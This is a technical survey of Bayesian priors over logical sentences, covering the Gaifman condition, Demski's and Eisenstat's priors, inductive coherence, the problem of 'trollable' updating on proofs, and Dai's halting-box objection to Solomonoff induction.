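If a coherent prior gives a general law positive probability, updating on enough of the law's instances brings the probability of the next instance close to 1. After enough black ravens, for example, the next raven is assigned a probability near 1 of being black. But the probability that all ravens are black may never get close to 1. For that, the prior must also satisfy the Gaifman condition, and no prior over the sentences of arithmetic can do so while giving every consistent sentence positive probability.

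### The Gaifman condition

Number the ravens 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let F(n) mean that raven n is black. Let p(n) be the probability that ravens 0 to n are all black. As n grows, p(n) can only fall or stay the same, because each raven adds a requirement. It cannot fall below the probability of the law, because the law implies every instance. So p(n) approaches a limit that is at least as large as the probability of the law. The *Gaifman condition* demands that the two be equal:

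P(all n have F) = the limit of P(F(0) and F(1) and … and F(n)) as n grows.

Once ravens 0 to n have turned out black, the law that all ravens are black has probability P(law)/p(n), where p(n) is the prior probability that ravens 0 to n are all black. This ratio approaches 1 only if P(law) is positive and p(n) approaches P(law) as n grows. Suppose P(law) is 0.10. If p(n) approaches 0.10, the probability of the law approaches 1. If p(n) approaches 0.15 instead, it approaches 2/3, and no number of black ravens will raise it above that.

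Predicting the next raven requires less of the prior. The probability that raven n + 1 is black, given that the first n are, is p(n + 1)/p(n). If p(n) approaches a positive limit, this ratio approaches 1. In the second case above, a reasoner becomes almost certain that each next raven will be black, yet still assigns a probability of about 1/3 to some raven not being black.

Evidence cannot raise the probability of a law that starts at zero. Hutter and colleagues describe a naive prior that tosses a separate fair coin for each raven. Under this prior, p(n) shrinks to zero, so the law has probability zero. After a million black ravens, the next one still has probability 1/2 of being black, and it is still certain that a non-black raven exists. The same problem arises if the prior is built only from sentences without "for all" or "there exists". They conclude that a prior must be built using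 quantified sentences, even if we only want predictions about individual ravens. Length-based priors over sentences include them, and they give a simple law a fairly large weight because it is a short sentence.

### The conflict with non-dogmatism

When the Gaifman condition fails, the limit of p(n) exceeds the probability of the law. By Gaifman's representation theorem, the excess is the total weight of the complete theories that contain every instance F(0), F(1), F(2), and so on, but also contain "some n lacks F". Such theories can be consistent because a proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of the instances, and these allow an exception at some other n.

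The exception in a structure that fits such a theory is one of the extra, nameless numbers mentioned earlier, called *non-standard numbers*. Hutter and colleagues give an example in a language with only zero and successor. They add a second chain, endless in both directions, to the usual numbers and let F fail at one member of that chain. A prior that puts all its weight on this interpretation gives every instance of the law probability 1 and the law itself probability 0.

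The Gaifman condition gives such theories a total weight of zero, but a non-dogmatic prior cannot always do that. The conflict occurs even in a language with one name, a, and one property, F. The sentence "a has F, but something lacks F" is consistent, so a non-dogmatic prior gives it positive probability. It can be true only if some object has no name. Since a is the only named object, the Gaifman condition makes "everything has F" as probable as "a has F", so "a has F, but something lacks F" must have probability zero.

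In arithmetic, the standard example is "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which means that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The sentence is therefore consistent with the axioms, and a non-dogmatic prior gives it positive probability. But for each particular n, Peano arithmetic proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. So for every n, the probability that none of the numbers from 0 to n codes such a proof is 1. The Gaifman condition then gives consistency probability 1 and inconsistency probability 0.

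Evidence cannot settle the disagreement. A coherent prior already assigns probability 1 to each particular number's failing to code a proof of 0 = 1, so confirming this by checking the number changes no probabilities. If a non-dogmatic prior gives inconsistency a probability of one in a million, that probability will still be one in a million after any number of checks.

Hutter and colleagues avoid the conflict by weakening non-dogmatism. They require positive probability only for sentences that are true in at least one separating interpretation, meaning one in which any two different properties differ at some named object. Their mixture of separating interpretations satisfies both this requirement and the Gaifman condition. They also prove that a prior satisfies both if and only if it can confirm every general law that holds in some separating interpretation. A prior confirms a law if the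 law's probability approaches 1 as its instances accumulate.

In pure arithmetic, the Gaifman condition forces a coherent prior to give every true sentence probability 1 before any evidence arrives. Peano arithmetic proves or refutes every sentence without quantifiers, so the prior gives each of them probability 1 or 0. If a law about such sentences is true, all its instances have probability 1, and the condition gives the law probability 1. If the law is false, one of its instances has probability 0, and so does the law. Repeating this argument one quantifier at a time extends the result to every sentence of arithmetic. Only statements with additional symbols, such as the predicate for black ravens, can remain uncertain.

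### General laws under Demski's prior

Demski's prior is non-dogmatic because his random process can draw any consistent sentence first. It therefore violates the Gaifman condition when Peano arithmetic is the background theory, and Demski acknowledges that it does not fully confirm generalisations.

For example, one rival to the raven law is the sentence "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and raven n is black exactly when n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". It is consistent with the axioms, so it has positive probability. It implies that raven 0 is black, raven 1 is black, and so on for every numeral, but also that some raven is not black. The law and its rival both predict every observation with certainty, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes.

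How much this matters depends on the weights. If the law has a prior probability of 0.01 and all rivals of this kind have a combined prior of 0.0001, the law's probability approaches 0.01/0.0101, or about 0.99. Predictions about the next raven still approach certainty. For a reasoner who only meets ravens with ordinary numbers, the loss seems minor.

### A coin that lands True 30% of the time

Many regularities are statistical, and here Demski had doubts even about the modified version of his prior, in which random programs list whole theories.

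*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proves that the modified prior has uniform coherence, which concerns how well computable approximations respect logical relations. Since the prior's weights come from programs, one might hope it also predicts data as well as Solomonoff's prior.

Demski argues that such a prior does not learn from evidence. Let S(n) be the sentence that flip n of a coin landed True, and suppose that the coin lands True 30% of the time and that no program can predict the individual flips. Consider only the first program that the process draws, and suppose it prints only sentences of the form "S(n)" or "not S(n)". It may print these in any order and skip any number of flips. After N − 1 flips, the prediction for flip N is a weighted average over the programs of this kind that have not been wrong so far.

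Some of these programs state a result for every flip. The best of them use random bits to imitate a 30% coin. Each flip they state has some chance of being wrong, and the average loss is the entropy of the coin:

0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(1/0.7) ≈ 0.88 bits per flip.

Other programs make predictions only from flip N onward. Earlier flips can't contradict them, so only the bits needed to specify N reduce their weight. The number 1,000 has ten binary digits and takes about 18 bits in the standard prefix-free code described earlier. At N = 1,000, these programs have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁸, and the programs that predict every flip have a weight of about 2⁻⁸⁸⁰. The ratio is about 10²⁵⁹. Both weights leave out the fixed length of the rest of the program.

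This makes predictions worse because the evidence has not selected among the silent programs. If the machine treats "S(1000)" and "not S(1000)" alike, the silent programs give flip 1,000 about a 1/2 probability of landing True, and the same happens at later flips. As N grows, the weight of the silent programs falls more slowly than any computable probability distribution over N. Solomonoff's prior avoids the problem because its machines print bits in sequence, so a program can print bit 1,000 only after printing the first 999.

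Demski calls the argument a proof sketch with a hole in it. It compares programs that predict every flip with programs that predict none of the earlier ones, and he could not rule out that programs predicting some of the earlier flips would let the prior learn. He thought this very unlikely, because any group of programs that learns has to state predictions so that the wrong ones are eliminated, and each prediction reduces the group's weight. He also expected a similar argument to apply to his original prior.

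A more basic difficulty is how the observed flips enter the calculation. Demski's comparison removes the programs that contradict the flips and leaves those that output nothing about them at full weight. This is correct if we add the flips to the axioms before starting the process. Conditioning instead means running the process without the flips and keeping only the finished theories that contain them. If the first program outputs nothing about the first 999 flips, later programs have to supply them, and the chance that their results match the observed flips is again only about 2⁻⁸⁸⁰.

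| First program drawn | Cost at N = 1,000 if the flips are axioms | Cost at N = 1,000 under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts every flip | about 880 bits | about 880 bits |
| Silent until flip 1,000 | about 18 bits | about 18 + 880 bits |

The modified prior learns the coin under conditioning. Some program of c bits imitates a coin that lands True 30% of the time. The process draws this program first with probability 2^(−c) and keeps the program's list, because no axiom constrains the flips. The prior therefore gives every sequence of flips at least 2^(−c) times the probability the coin gives it, which means the prior dominates the coin's distribution. Solomonoff's bound on prediction error requires only coherence and dominance. If c is 100, the expected squared error, summed over all flips, is at most about 35.

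Demski's argument is therefore an objection to adding observations as axioms, not to the prior itself. Adding them is tempting in practice because conditioning by running the process would mean discarding all but about one in every 2⁸⁸⁰ runs.

### A predicate that holds in 90% of cases

Participants in a discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's December 2013 workshop disagreed about a similar question of conditioning. The workshop focused more on applying a known frequency to a single case than on learning a frequency from cases. Hahn lists this among the properties of a good prior. If we learn that 90% of a series of statements are true, each one should have a probability of about 0.9, unless logic implies otherwise. Paul Christiano, another participant, pointed out that Demski's prior seems to lack this property.

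Suppose no axiom constrains the property F, and we learn that F holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. In Hahn's account, Demski's process tosses a fair coin for each of roughly the first 2 × 10⁹⁹ cases it reaches. About half of these come out false, which uses up all the exceptions, so the remaining 8 × 10⁹⁹ cases must be true. The average probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, as it should be. But the process tends to reach cases with short descriptions first, so their probability stays near 0.5.

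This affects some ordinary-looking numbers. One example is the number formed by the last hundred digits before the decimal point in the product of π and a tower of powers of 7. It has a short description, so the prior assigns a probability of about 0.5 to F holding for it. In effect, the prior treats numbers with short descriptions as likely exceptions to the trend, though nothing connects them with F.

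A commenter in the online discussion replied that Hahn had conditioned incorrectly. Suppose we learn that exactly one of three independent statements a, b and c is true. Hahn's procedure tosses a coin for a first, so a gets probability 1/2, and b and c get 1/4 each. Proper conditioning starts with the eight equally likely combinations of truth values and keeps the three in which exactly one statement is true, so each statement has probability 1/3. By the same reasoning, each of the 10¹⁰⁰ cases should have probability 0.9.

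Hahn answered that the process also draws the sentence "exactly one of *a*, *b* and *c* is true", and may draw it early. Suppose the process settles *a* first, then this sentence, then *b*, then *c*. Then *a* is true in half of the runs in which the sentence is true. Proper conditioning now assigns probability 1/2 to *a*, so the bias returns.

Hahn's answer seems right for the original example. If the process settled all 10¹⁰⁰ cases by fair coin tosses before it reached the 90% sentence, the chance that exactly 90% came out true would be less than 2^(−10⁹⁹). So in almost all runs where the sentence is true, the process must have drawn it, or something that implies it, much earlier.

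Another participant objected that a simple rule might make 90% of the cases true. "F holds for exactly the numbers not divisible by 10" does this, and it is far more probable than any particular pattern of coin tosses. Hahn then asked about a sequence that no simple rule fits. A respondent answered that a theory can define F(n) as "G(n) or H(n)", where G and H behave like independent coin tosses. This gives F a probability of about 0.75, and variations can bring it closer to 0.9. But the respondent conceded that the simpler cases might stay closer to 0.5, so the objection to the original prior largely stands.

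Hahn's preferred repair is to condition on "a case drawn at random, with short cases more likely, is true with probability 90%" instead of "90% of the cases are true". The simple cases then count for most of the average, so they cannot stay near 0.5. But the language has no way to refer to the weights. Hahn suggests adding symbols for them and extending the definition of coherence to cover these symbols, but does not give a finished construction.

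### Updating the universal prior on scattered bits

The priors over sentences have the rules of logic built in. cousin_it proposed, and later retracted, letting the universal prior M learn them from examples. A program searches through the proofs of Peano arithmetic in order of length. When it proves sentence number N, we update M on bit N being 1, and when it disproves the sentence, we update on bit N being 0. We skip the bits in between. cousin_it hoped that M would learn any computable regularity in these bits, including rules such as "if A and 'A implies B' are provable, so is B".

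Vanessa Kosoy replied that the known theorems prove less than that. A 2011 result of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane shows that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict a regular subsequence, such as even-numbered bits that are always 1, even if the other bits follow no pattern. It does not cover relations between bits in general. If a computable rule makes two future bits equal, nobody has proved that M will give both the same probability in advance, only that M will predict the later bit correctly after seeing every bit before it, including the earlier one of the pair. Logical rules are mostly relations of this kind, and the proposal skips most of the earlier bits that M would need to see.

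In reply, cousin_it gave a simple counterexample to the intuition behind the proposal. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to each of two hypotheses:

- All even-numbered bits are 0, and the odd-numbered bits are random.
- All odd-numbered bits are 0, and the even-numbered bits are random.

If every bit is 0, the probability of the first hypothesis alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, even though the even-numbered bits are always 0. The first bit lowers it to 1/3, because a 0 there is certain under the second hypothesis but has probability 1/2 under the first. The second bit raises it back to 1/2 for the opposite reason. This is consistent with the theorem of Hutter and colleagues, in which the evidence consists only of instances of the law. Here the odd-numbered bits are also evidence, and they keep favouring the rival hypothesis. cousin_it doubted that anything similar could happen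 with M and computable hypotheses, but could not prove that it couldn't.

Scott Garrabrant raised a related problem in the comments. Suppose the even-numbered bits are always 1 and the odd-numbered bits are uncomputable, and add to M a hypothesis that predicts every odd-numbered bit correctly. Each odd-numbered bit doubles its weight relative to a hypothesis that treats those bits as coin tosses. It can then assign a probability of 90% to a 0 at the next even-numbered place, and its weight falls by a factor of ten when the bit turns out to be 1. Four more odd-numbered bits more than restore that weight, and it can then make the same wrong prediction again. The mixture therefore never converges on the simple pattern in the even-numbered bits.

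cousin_it replied that this is an objection to Bayesian updating in general. Garrabrant agreed, but limited it to cases in which the prior gives the true sequence probability zero. Logic is such a case for M, which gives the complete extensions of Peano arithmetic zero weight.

Even successful learning might not be useful. Wei Dai, another commenter, described a short program that searches all proofs up to some length, such as 10¹⁰⁰, prints the results it finds, and tosses a coin for each remaining sentence. This program would fit all the bits that the proposal supplies, so updating would concentrate the weight on programs like it, whose predictions are no better than chance for any sentence their search doesn't settle.

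## Can a reasoner with limited time compute and update such a prior?

No program can compute a coherent prior over the sentences of arithmetic, even to within 1/4. Programs can approach some of these priors in the limit, including Demski's. But the estimates may be useless until the program has found a proof, and a reasoner that updates on theorems as they arrive may never settle on a probability.

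### Why no coherent prior is computable

Let P be coherent over Peano arithmetic, and suppose a program estimates P(A) to within 1/4 for every sentence A. Provable sentences have probability 1, so their estimates are at least 3/4. Refutable sentences have probability 0, so their estimates are at most 1/4. The program would therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones if it answered "yes" when the estimate is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. Separating them is easier than deciding which sentences are provable, because either answer is acceptable for an undecidable sentence.

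No program can always halt, answer "yes" to every provable sentence and answer "no" to every refutable one. Suppose a program S could. The substitution behind the diagonal lemma lets us write a program D that refers to its own code. D runs S on the sentence "D outputs 0", then outputs 1 if S answers "yes" and 0 if S answers "no".

If S answers "yes", then D outputs 1. Peano arithmetic can check this finite computation, so it refutes "D outputs 0", and the correct answer was "no". If S answers "no", then D outputs 0, Peano arithmetic proves this, and the correct answer was "yes". Either way S gives a wrong answer, so no such program exists. The proof works for any consistent theory that can check computations.

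Philosophers had a related complaint about the probability axioms, called the problem of *logical omniscience*. A coherent reasoner is certain of every consequence of its beliefs, including the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) uses the sixth decimal digit of π, which is 2, and notes that any other expected value for it is incoherent. Demski repeats Gaifman's example of the mathematician Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime. This belief was false and, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1, but nobody proved this in his lifetime.

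One response is to require less than full coherence. In 1983, the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed enforcing only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In 2004, Gaifman proposed restricting the rules of deduction, so that equivalent sentences need not have equal probabilities. Paul Christiano also relaxed the constraints in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, a 2014 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* announcement, he suggests a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. It is hard to weaken logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner while keeping useful inferences. Christiano also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics.

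### Sampling with a rising time limit

Another response is to keep coherence as a goal and approach it by computation. Demski's random process requires a test of whether each new sentence is consistent with those already kept, and no program can carry out this test in general. His approximation replaces it with a search that has a time limit t, starting at 1. To estimate the probability of A:

1. Start with an empty list.
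2. Draw a sentence from the grammar and add it to the list.
3. Search for a contradiction in the list for time t. If the search finds one, remove the sentence just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list contains A or "not A", and record which one it is.
5. Increase t by 1 and return to step 1.

The estimate is the fraction of runs that end with A. Any contradiction has a finite proof, so a long enough search will find it. As t rises, the chance that a run contains an undetected contradiction falls towards zero, and the remaining runs follow the same probabilities as the ideal process. The estimate therefore converges to P(A).

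Convergence can be slow. Suppose A is a theorem, refuting "not A" takes a million units of time, and the grammar treats A and "not A" alike. About half of the first million runs end with "not A". Nearly all later runs end with A, but the early ones still count, so the estimate is about 3/4 after two million runs and doesn't reach 0.99 until about fifty million. No program can calculate in general how many runs are enough, because that would make P computable.

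Demski sees some merit in the early estimates. Until the search finds a proof, the sampling treats a theorem like any undecided sentence, and its probability depends on how well it fits the accepted evidence. He expects the probability of a general law to rise as its instances are added to the evidence, even if its proof is too long to find, but he says that making this precise requires further assumptions about the approximation.

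Convergence alone doesn't guarantee reasonable probabilities along the way. A program could give every theorem a probability of 0.001 until it found a proof, then switch to 1, and still converge to a coherent prior. This matters most for statements about computations. Peano arithmetic proves the output of any program that halts, and the proof can list the program's steps. An approximation that is reasonable only after finding the proof may therefore be reasonable only after running the program, when the output is already known.

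### Inductive coherence

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, propose a condition on the estimates themselves. Let Mₙ(A) be the estimate for sentence A at stage n. A sequence of sentences A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on is *quickly computable* if a program can print them in order and reaches the nth within a time polynomial in n. The estimates are *inductively coherent* if they meet three conditions:

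- The estimate for a contradiction goes to 0.
- If a sequence is quickly computable and each Aₙ provably implies the next sentence, then Mₙ(Aₙ) converges.
- If three sequences are quickly computable, and for every n it is provable that exactly one of Aₙ, Bₙ and Cₙ is true, then Mₙ(Aₙ) + Mₙ(Bₙ) + Mₙ(Cₙ) goes to 1.

In these conditions the stage rises with the position in the sequence, so the estimates have to keep up with the program that prints the sentences. Suppose a program quickly prints an endless list of theorems whose shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. Let Aₙ be the nth theorem, and let Bₙ and Cₙ be a fixed contradiction. It is provable that exactly one of the three is true, and the estimates for the contradiction go to 0, so Mₙ(Aₙ) must go to 1. When n is large, the nth theorem therefore has a probability close to 1 at stage n, even though its proof may be far too long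 to find by then.

Estimates of this kind also reflect relations between computations. If a program f outputs 0, outputs 1 or runs forever on each input n, the stage-n estimates for "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "neither" must have a sum that approaches 1 as n grows, even if f takes a very long time to run. The conditions also cover single sentences, because repeating one sentence forever gives a quickly computable sequence. The estimates for each sentence therefore converge, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the limits are coherent.

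They obtain such estimates from the modified Demski prior, in which random programs print whole lists of sentences. At stage n, the algorithm takes 2ⁿ random strings of 2ⁿ bits, runs each as a program for 2ⁿ steps, and considers the printed lists in turn. It keeps a list if a search through proofs of length up to 2ⁿ finds no contradiction with the axioms and the lists already kept. It also rejects a list if, with that list added, the search can refute both some further sentence and its negation. Mₙ(A) is the probability that the kept lists include the sentence A.

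Suppose a 20-bit program prints the list of theorems. A random string begins with this program with probability 2⁻²⁰, so among about five million strings, there is a 99% chance that at least one begins with it. From stage 23 onwards, the algorithm has more strings than that. Some earlier list might contradict the theorems, but any such contradiction has a finite proof. With high probability, the search finds all the proofs it needs by some fixed stage and removes the false lists. After that, the algorithm keeps the list of theorems because nothing contradicts it, and accepts the nth theorem at stage n without a separate proof. Demski's original process cannot do this because it has to draw every theorem separately.

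The guarantee concerns the number of stages, and a single stage can take an enormous amount of time. Stage 10 already averages over all the values of about a million random bits, or about 2 to the power of a million cases. Inductive coherence therefore shows that good estimates can come at earlier stages than proofs, but it doesn't make them quick to compute.

It also leaves out statistical patterns. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect that their estimates would give the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π a probability of 1/10 of being 7. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) had dealt with such cases separately. Its test uses the numbers 3 ↑ⁿ 3, where each step repeats the previous operation. The first number is 3³, or 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s. All of these are powers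 of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with 1. A program passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is 1" approaches 0.301 as n grows, within a fixed bound on running time.

Their algorithm compares how often sentences are true in the classes that short programs pick out. It passes the test if no quick program can find a better pattern in these digits. But they could not show that its probabilities converge for undecidable sentences, and *Inductive Coherence* leaves open how to combine the two approaches.

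### True laws and "for all, there exists" sentences

Estimates that converge to a coherent prior can still be wrong about general laws, since a non-dogmatic prior never becomes certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. A natural goal is to find computable estimates that approach 1 on every true sentence of the form "all n have F", where a program can check F for each n. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form.

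Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved at a workshop in July 2013 that such estimates go wrong on some sentences of the form "for every n there is an m such that R holds of n and m", where a program can check R. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it states that for every n there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2014), estimates that approach 1 on every true "for all" sentence and satisfy some plausible coherence conditions give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true sentences of the "for all, there exists" form.

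A program produces the estimates, so arithmetic can describe them. The diagonal lemma then gives a self-referential sentence H that is provably equivalent to "For every n, the estimate for H is below 1/100 at some time after n."

Suppose H is false. Then for some time n, the sentence "after time n, the estimate for H is never below 1/100" is true. Because it is a true "for all" sentence, its estimates approach 1. It implies "not H", so if the estimates respect implication and negation in the limit, those for "not H" approach 1 and those for H approach 0. This contradicts the estimates for H staying at or above 1/100, so H is true, and its estimates fall below 1/100 infinitely often. If they converge, the limit is at most 1/100. The same construction works for any positive threshold.

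This argument does not apply to Demski's prior, because that prior already fails to become certain of some true laws. The theorem does limit how far anyone can fix this failure, since an approximation that learned every true law of the simplest kind would give some more complex truths a probability near zero.

### An adversary who chooses the order of proofs

A Bayesian might prefer to start with a computable assignment of probabilities and condition on each newly proved theorem, rather than revise estimates by running a program's search for longer, as above. Such an assignment can be coherent in the weaker sense that it obeys the probability axioms for the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that with such an assignment, the order of the proofs can prevent the probabilities from converging.

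The simplest version is due mainly to Scott Garrabrant. It assumes that no theorem starts with probability 0. Let x be a sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Some theorem t must have probability at most 1/2 given x. Otherwise, given x, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2, so the assignment would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones. An adversary can search for t by going through the theorems and computing their probabilities given x.

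The adversary then proves "x implies t" to the reasoner. This is a theorem because t is one. Suppose that x has probability 0.6 and that t has probability 0.4 given x:

| Case | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| x and t | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| x and not t | 0.36 | 0 |
| not x | 0.40 | 0.625 |

The proof rules out only cases in which x is true, so the probability of x falls from 0.6 to 0.375. Each such step at least halves the odds of x, so ten steps reduce even odds to less than 1 in 1,000. The adversary can raise the probability again by proving that "not x" implies theorems which the reasoner doubts. If x is undecidable and never reaches probability 0 or 1, the adversary can alternate between the two methods forever and push the probability as close to 0 and 1 as desired, while proving only true statements.

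A single step of such updating is familiar in mathematics. For example, someone who learns that the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox (that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the same size) may come to doubt the axiom.

The adversary can also mislead the reasoner about sentences that will later be proved or refuted, so the problem matters even if nobody needs stable beliefs about undecidable sentences. Demski worries less about a hostile outsider than about a reasoner that misleads itself through its choice of which proofs to look for. He also reports a diagnosis from a discussion at MIRI, that the reasoner ignores how the evidence was selected. For example, coloured balls drawn at random from a ball pit give different evidence about the pit than balls someone picked to make a point.

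Conditioning on "t is provable" instead of t does not prevent the swings. Demski had favoured conditioning on provability because he thought a reasoner planning for a possible proof should respond to the proof as it would have endorsed beforehand. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, written after the theorem, he calls that setting highly questionable as a model of bounded rationality.

### Eisenstat's prior

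Sam Eisenstat found a computable prior that takes some account of how proofs arrive. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes it as the old Demski prior, but requiring only propositional consistency, meaning consistency under the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A weight function μ gives every sentence a positive weight, which can depend on length. The process draws sentences according to μ and discards any that are propositionally inconsistent with those already kept. Truth tables can check this in finite time.

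Eisenstat adds a new way to update, which treats the random sequence as the order in which truths are revealed. When someone proves a sentence, the reasoner conditions on that sentence being the next one in the sequence, not only on its being true. Later sentences are still drawn with the same weights. If x is consistent with everything revealed so far, it could be drawn next, so its probability is at least μ(x). For the same reason, the probability of "not x" is at least μ(not x). The probability of x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x) until the proofs settle it.

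For example, suppose that x and "not x" each have weight 1/4, that ten unrelated statements and their negations share the remaining 1/2 equally, and that implications have negligible weight. Someone then proves that x implies each of the ten statements. Under ordinary conditioning, each proof halves the odds of x, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/1025. Under Eisenstat's update, it falls only to about 0.34, because the reasoner has to consider what the process will draw next, and x has as much weight as the ten negations that could rule it out combined.

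The probabilities also converge, and the limit depends on which sentences the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. For any sentence x, choose a finite set of sentences large enough that the process will almost certainly draw x or "not x" before anything outside the set. At some point, the reasoner will have seen every relation among these sentences that the proofs will ever reveal. After that, a theorem that connects x with a sentence outside the set has almost no effect on the probability of x. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent over Peano arithmetic.

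These guarantees are weaker for long sentences. If μ falls with length in the usual way, the probability of a 40-bit sentence can still move between about 10⁻¹² and 1 − 10⁻¹². A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given threshold, so an adversary may still move the probabilities of all the others across almost the whole range. Updating also never accounts for the fact that someone is selecting the proofs. After any number of one-sided revelations, the next sentence is still modelled as a draw from the same fixed weights.

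The main advantage of Eisenstat's modified Demski prior is that a program can compute its probabilities to any accuracy within a known time. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that this is possible because, for any sentence x, the process will almost certainly have drawn x or "not x" by then. If the process drew programs that print endless lists, one of them might print x at any later time, and no such limit would exist. The post therefore expresses doubt that a prior of this kind can give an infinite list such as the Peano axioms positive probability. It proposes drawing programs that accept or reject each new sentence within a time limit, and learning which of these rules hold. But some rules eventually reject both a sentence and its negation, and the post doesn't solve that problem.

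Even propositional consistency takes a lot of computation. A formula with 100 basic statements has 2¹⁰⁰ rows in its truth table, and a consistent prior must assign the formula probability 1 if it is true in every row and 0 if it is false in every row. Eisenstat's prior shows that Bayesian updating on proofs need not diverge, but it still requires omniscience about a smaller part of logic.

### The same problem for strings

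The universal prior M is not computable either. Its defenders have replies to this objection and to the objection that M depends on the choice of universal machine, but Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the two replies undermine each other.

Two universal machines give different priors, but each prior dominates the other. After normalisation, a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins therefore implies that their predictions merge with probability one as data accumulate. This addresses the objection that the prior depends on the choice of machine. Using computable approximations addresses the objection that the prior can't be computed, but these approximations need not dominate one another, so their predictions are not guaranteed to merge.

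An argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 shows how computable priors can differ. For any computable prior p, one can compute a sequence in which p gives each bit a probability of at most 1/2, given the bits before it. The probability p gives to the first n bits is then at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ, so the whole sequence has probability zero under p. Another computable prior can give the same sequence positive probability.

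If p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, it gives probability zero to the infinite sequence of all zeros. Suppose q gives that sequence probability 1/2 and divides the rest as p does. After twenty zeros, q gives a probability close to 1 that all later bits will be 0, while p still gives this probability zero. Further zeros widen the gap. Neth cites a more general 2018 theorem by Nielsen and Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to something to which another gives probability zero, the first must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

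We could accept only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. Their predictions would then merge, but by Putnam's argument they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, and M was attractive because it ruled out none. Spending more time on each successive bit doesn't help, because any computable schedule that produces coherent predictions defines a single computable prior, to which the same argument applies.

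A referee suggested to Neth that a reasoner could hold M itself as its prior and use approximations only to calculate and report its probabilities. Disagreement between the approximations would then be a calculation error and would not affect what the reasoner believes. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if a reasoner could adopt an uncomputable prior. He doubts that any physical reasoner can, because it seems able to represent and act on only a computable one, though he leaves open what makes a prior belong to a particular reasoner. The dilemma is less of a problem for subjective Bayesians, because they never claimed that one prior was right for everyone.

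## Does every length-based prior miss some hypothesis that can be described?

If a language can define a prior P, it also has short descriptions of objects to which P gives far too little probability. A prior can give every description in a language the probability its length warrants only if the language cannot define that prior. A richer language then describes hypotheses to which the prior gives probability zero. These are theorems, but people disagree about whether a reasoner loses anything by missing such hypotheses.

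### The halting box

The best-known example comes from a mailing-list post by Dai (2005), *is induction unformalizable?* Aliens contact Earth and claim that some laws of physics are uncomputable. They offer to sell sealed boxes that decide whether any given program halts, and they give away one box as a sample. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no mistake. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses M as its prior, which gives probability zero to the existence of such a box. It therefore attributes all the correct answers to chance and forbids the sale.

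A person would also doubt the aliens at first, but enough correct answers would change their mind. M cannot make the same update, because no program prints the box's answers for programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a machine fed coin tosses has a positive chance of printing a particular infinite sequence only if some ordinary program prints it too. The probability that M gives to the first n answers therefore goes to zero as n grows.

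The story is exaggerated in one respect, because M does much better than chance on these answers. Suppose that exactly m of the first 2^k programs halt. A program that contains the numbers k and m can run all 2^k programs side by side until m of them have halted. The rest will never halt, so it can then print every answer correctly. For the first million answers, k is 20, and the two numbers take about 30 bits. M therefore gives these answers a probability of at least about 2⁻³⁰, up to a constant factor, while a fair coin gives them about 2^(−1,000,000). But each such program is correct only for the first 2^k answers. As the answers accumulate, the weight moves to longer and longer programs, none of which fits the whole series.

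Dai points out that a prior based on more powerful machines has the same problem. If the programs can consult a halting box, the prior includes the aliens' product. But Turing's proof that no program decides halting also applies to programs that can consult such a box, so this prior gives probability zero to a stronger box that decides which of those programs halt.

### The argument from Tarski's theorem

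Dai had earlier proposed skipping all of these levels by counting descriptions in formal set theory instead of programs. With an alphabet of n symbols, a description of l symbols contributes n^(−l) to the probability of the object it describes. Set theory can describe which programs halt, so this prior gives the halting box a positive probability. But Dai later found that it gives probability zero to a device that decides whether any given sentence of set theory is true.

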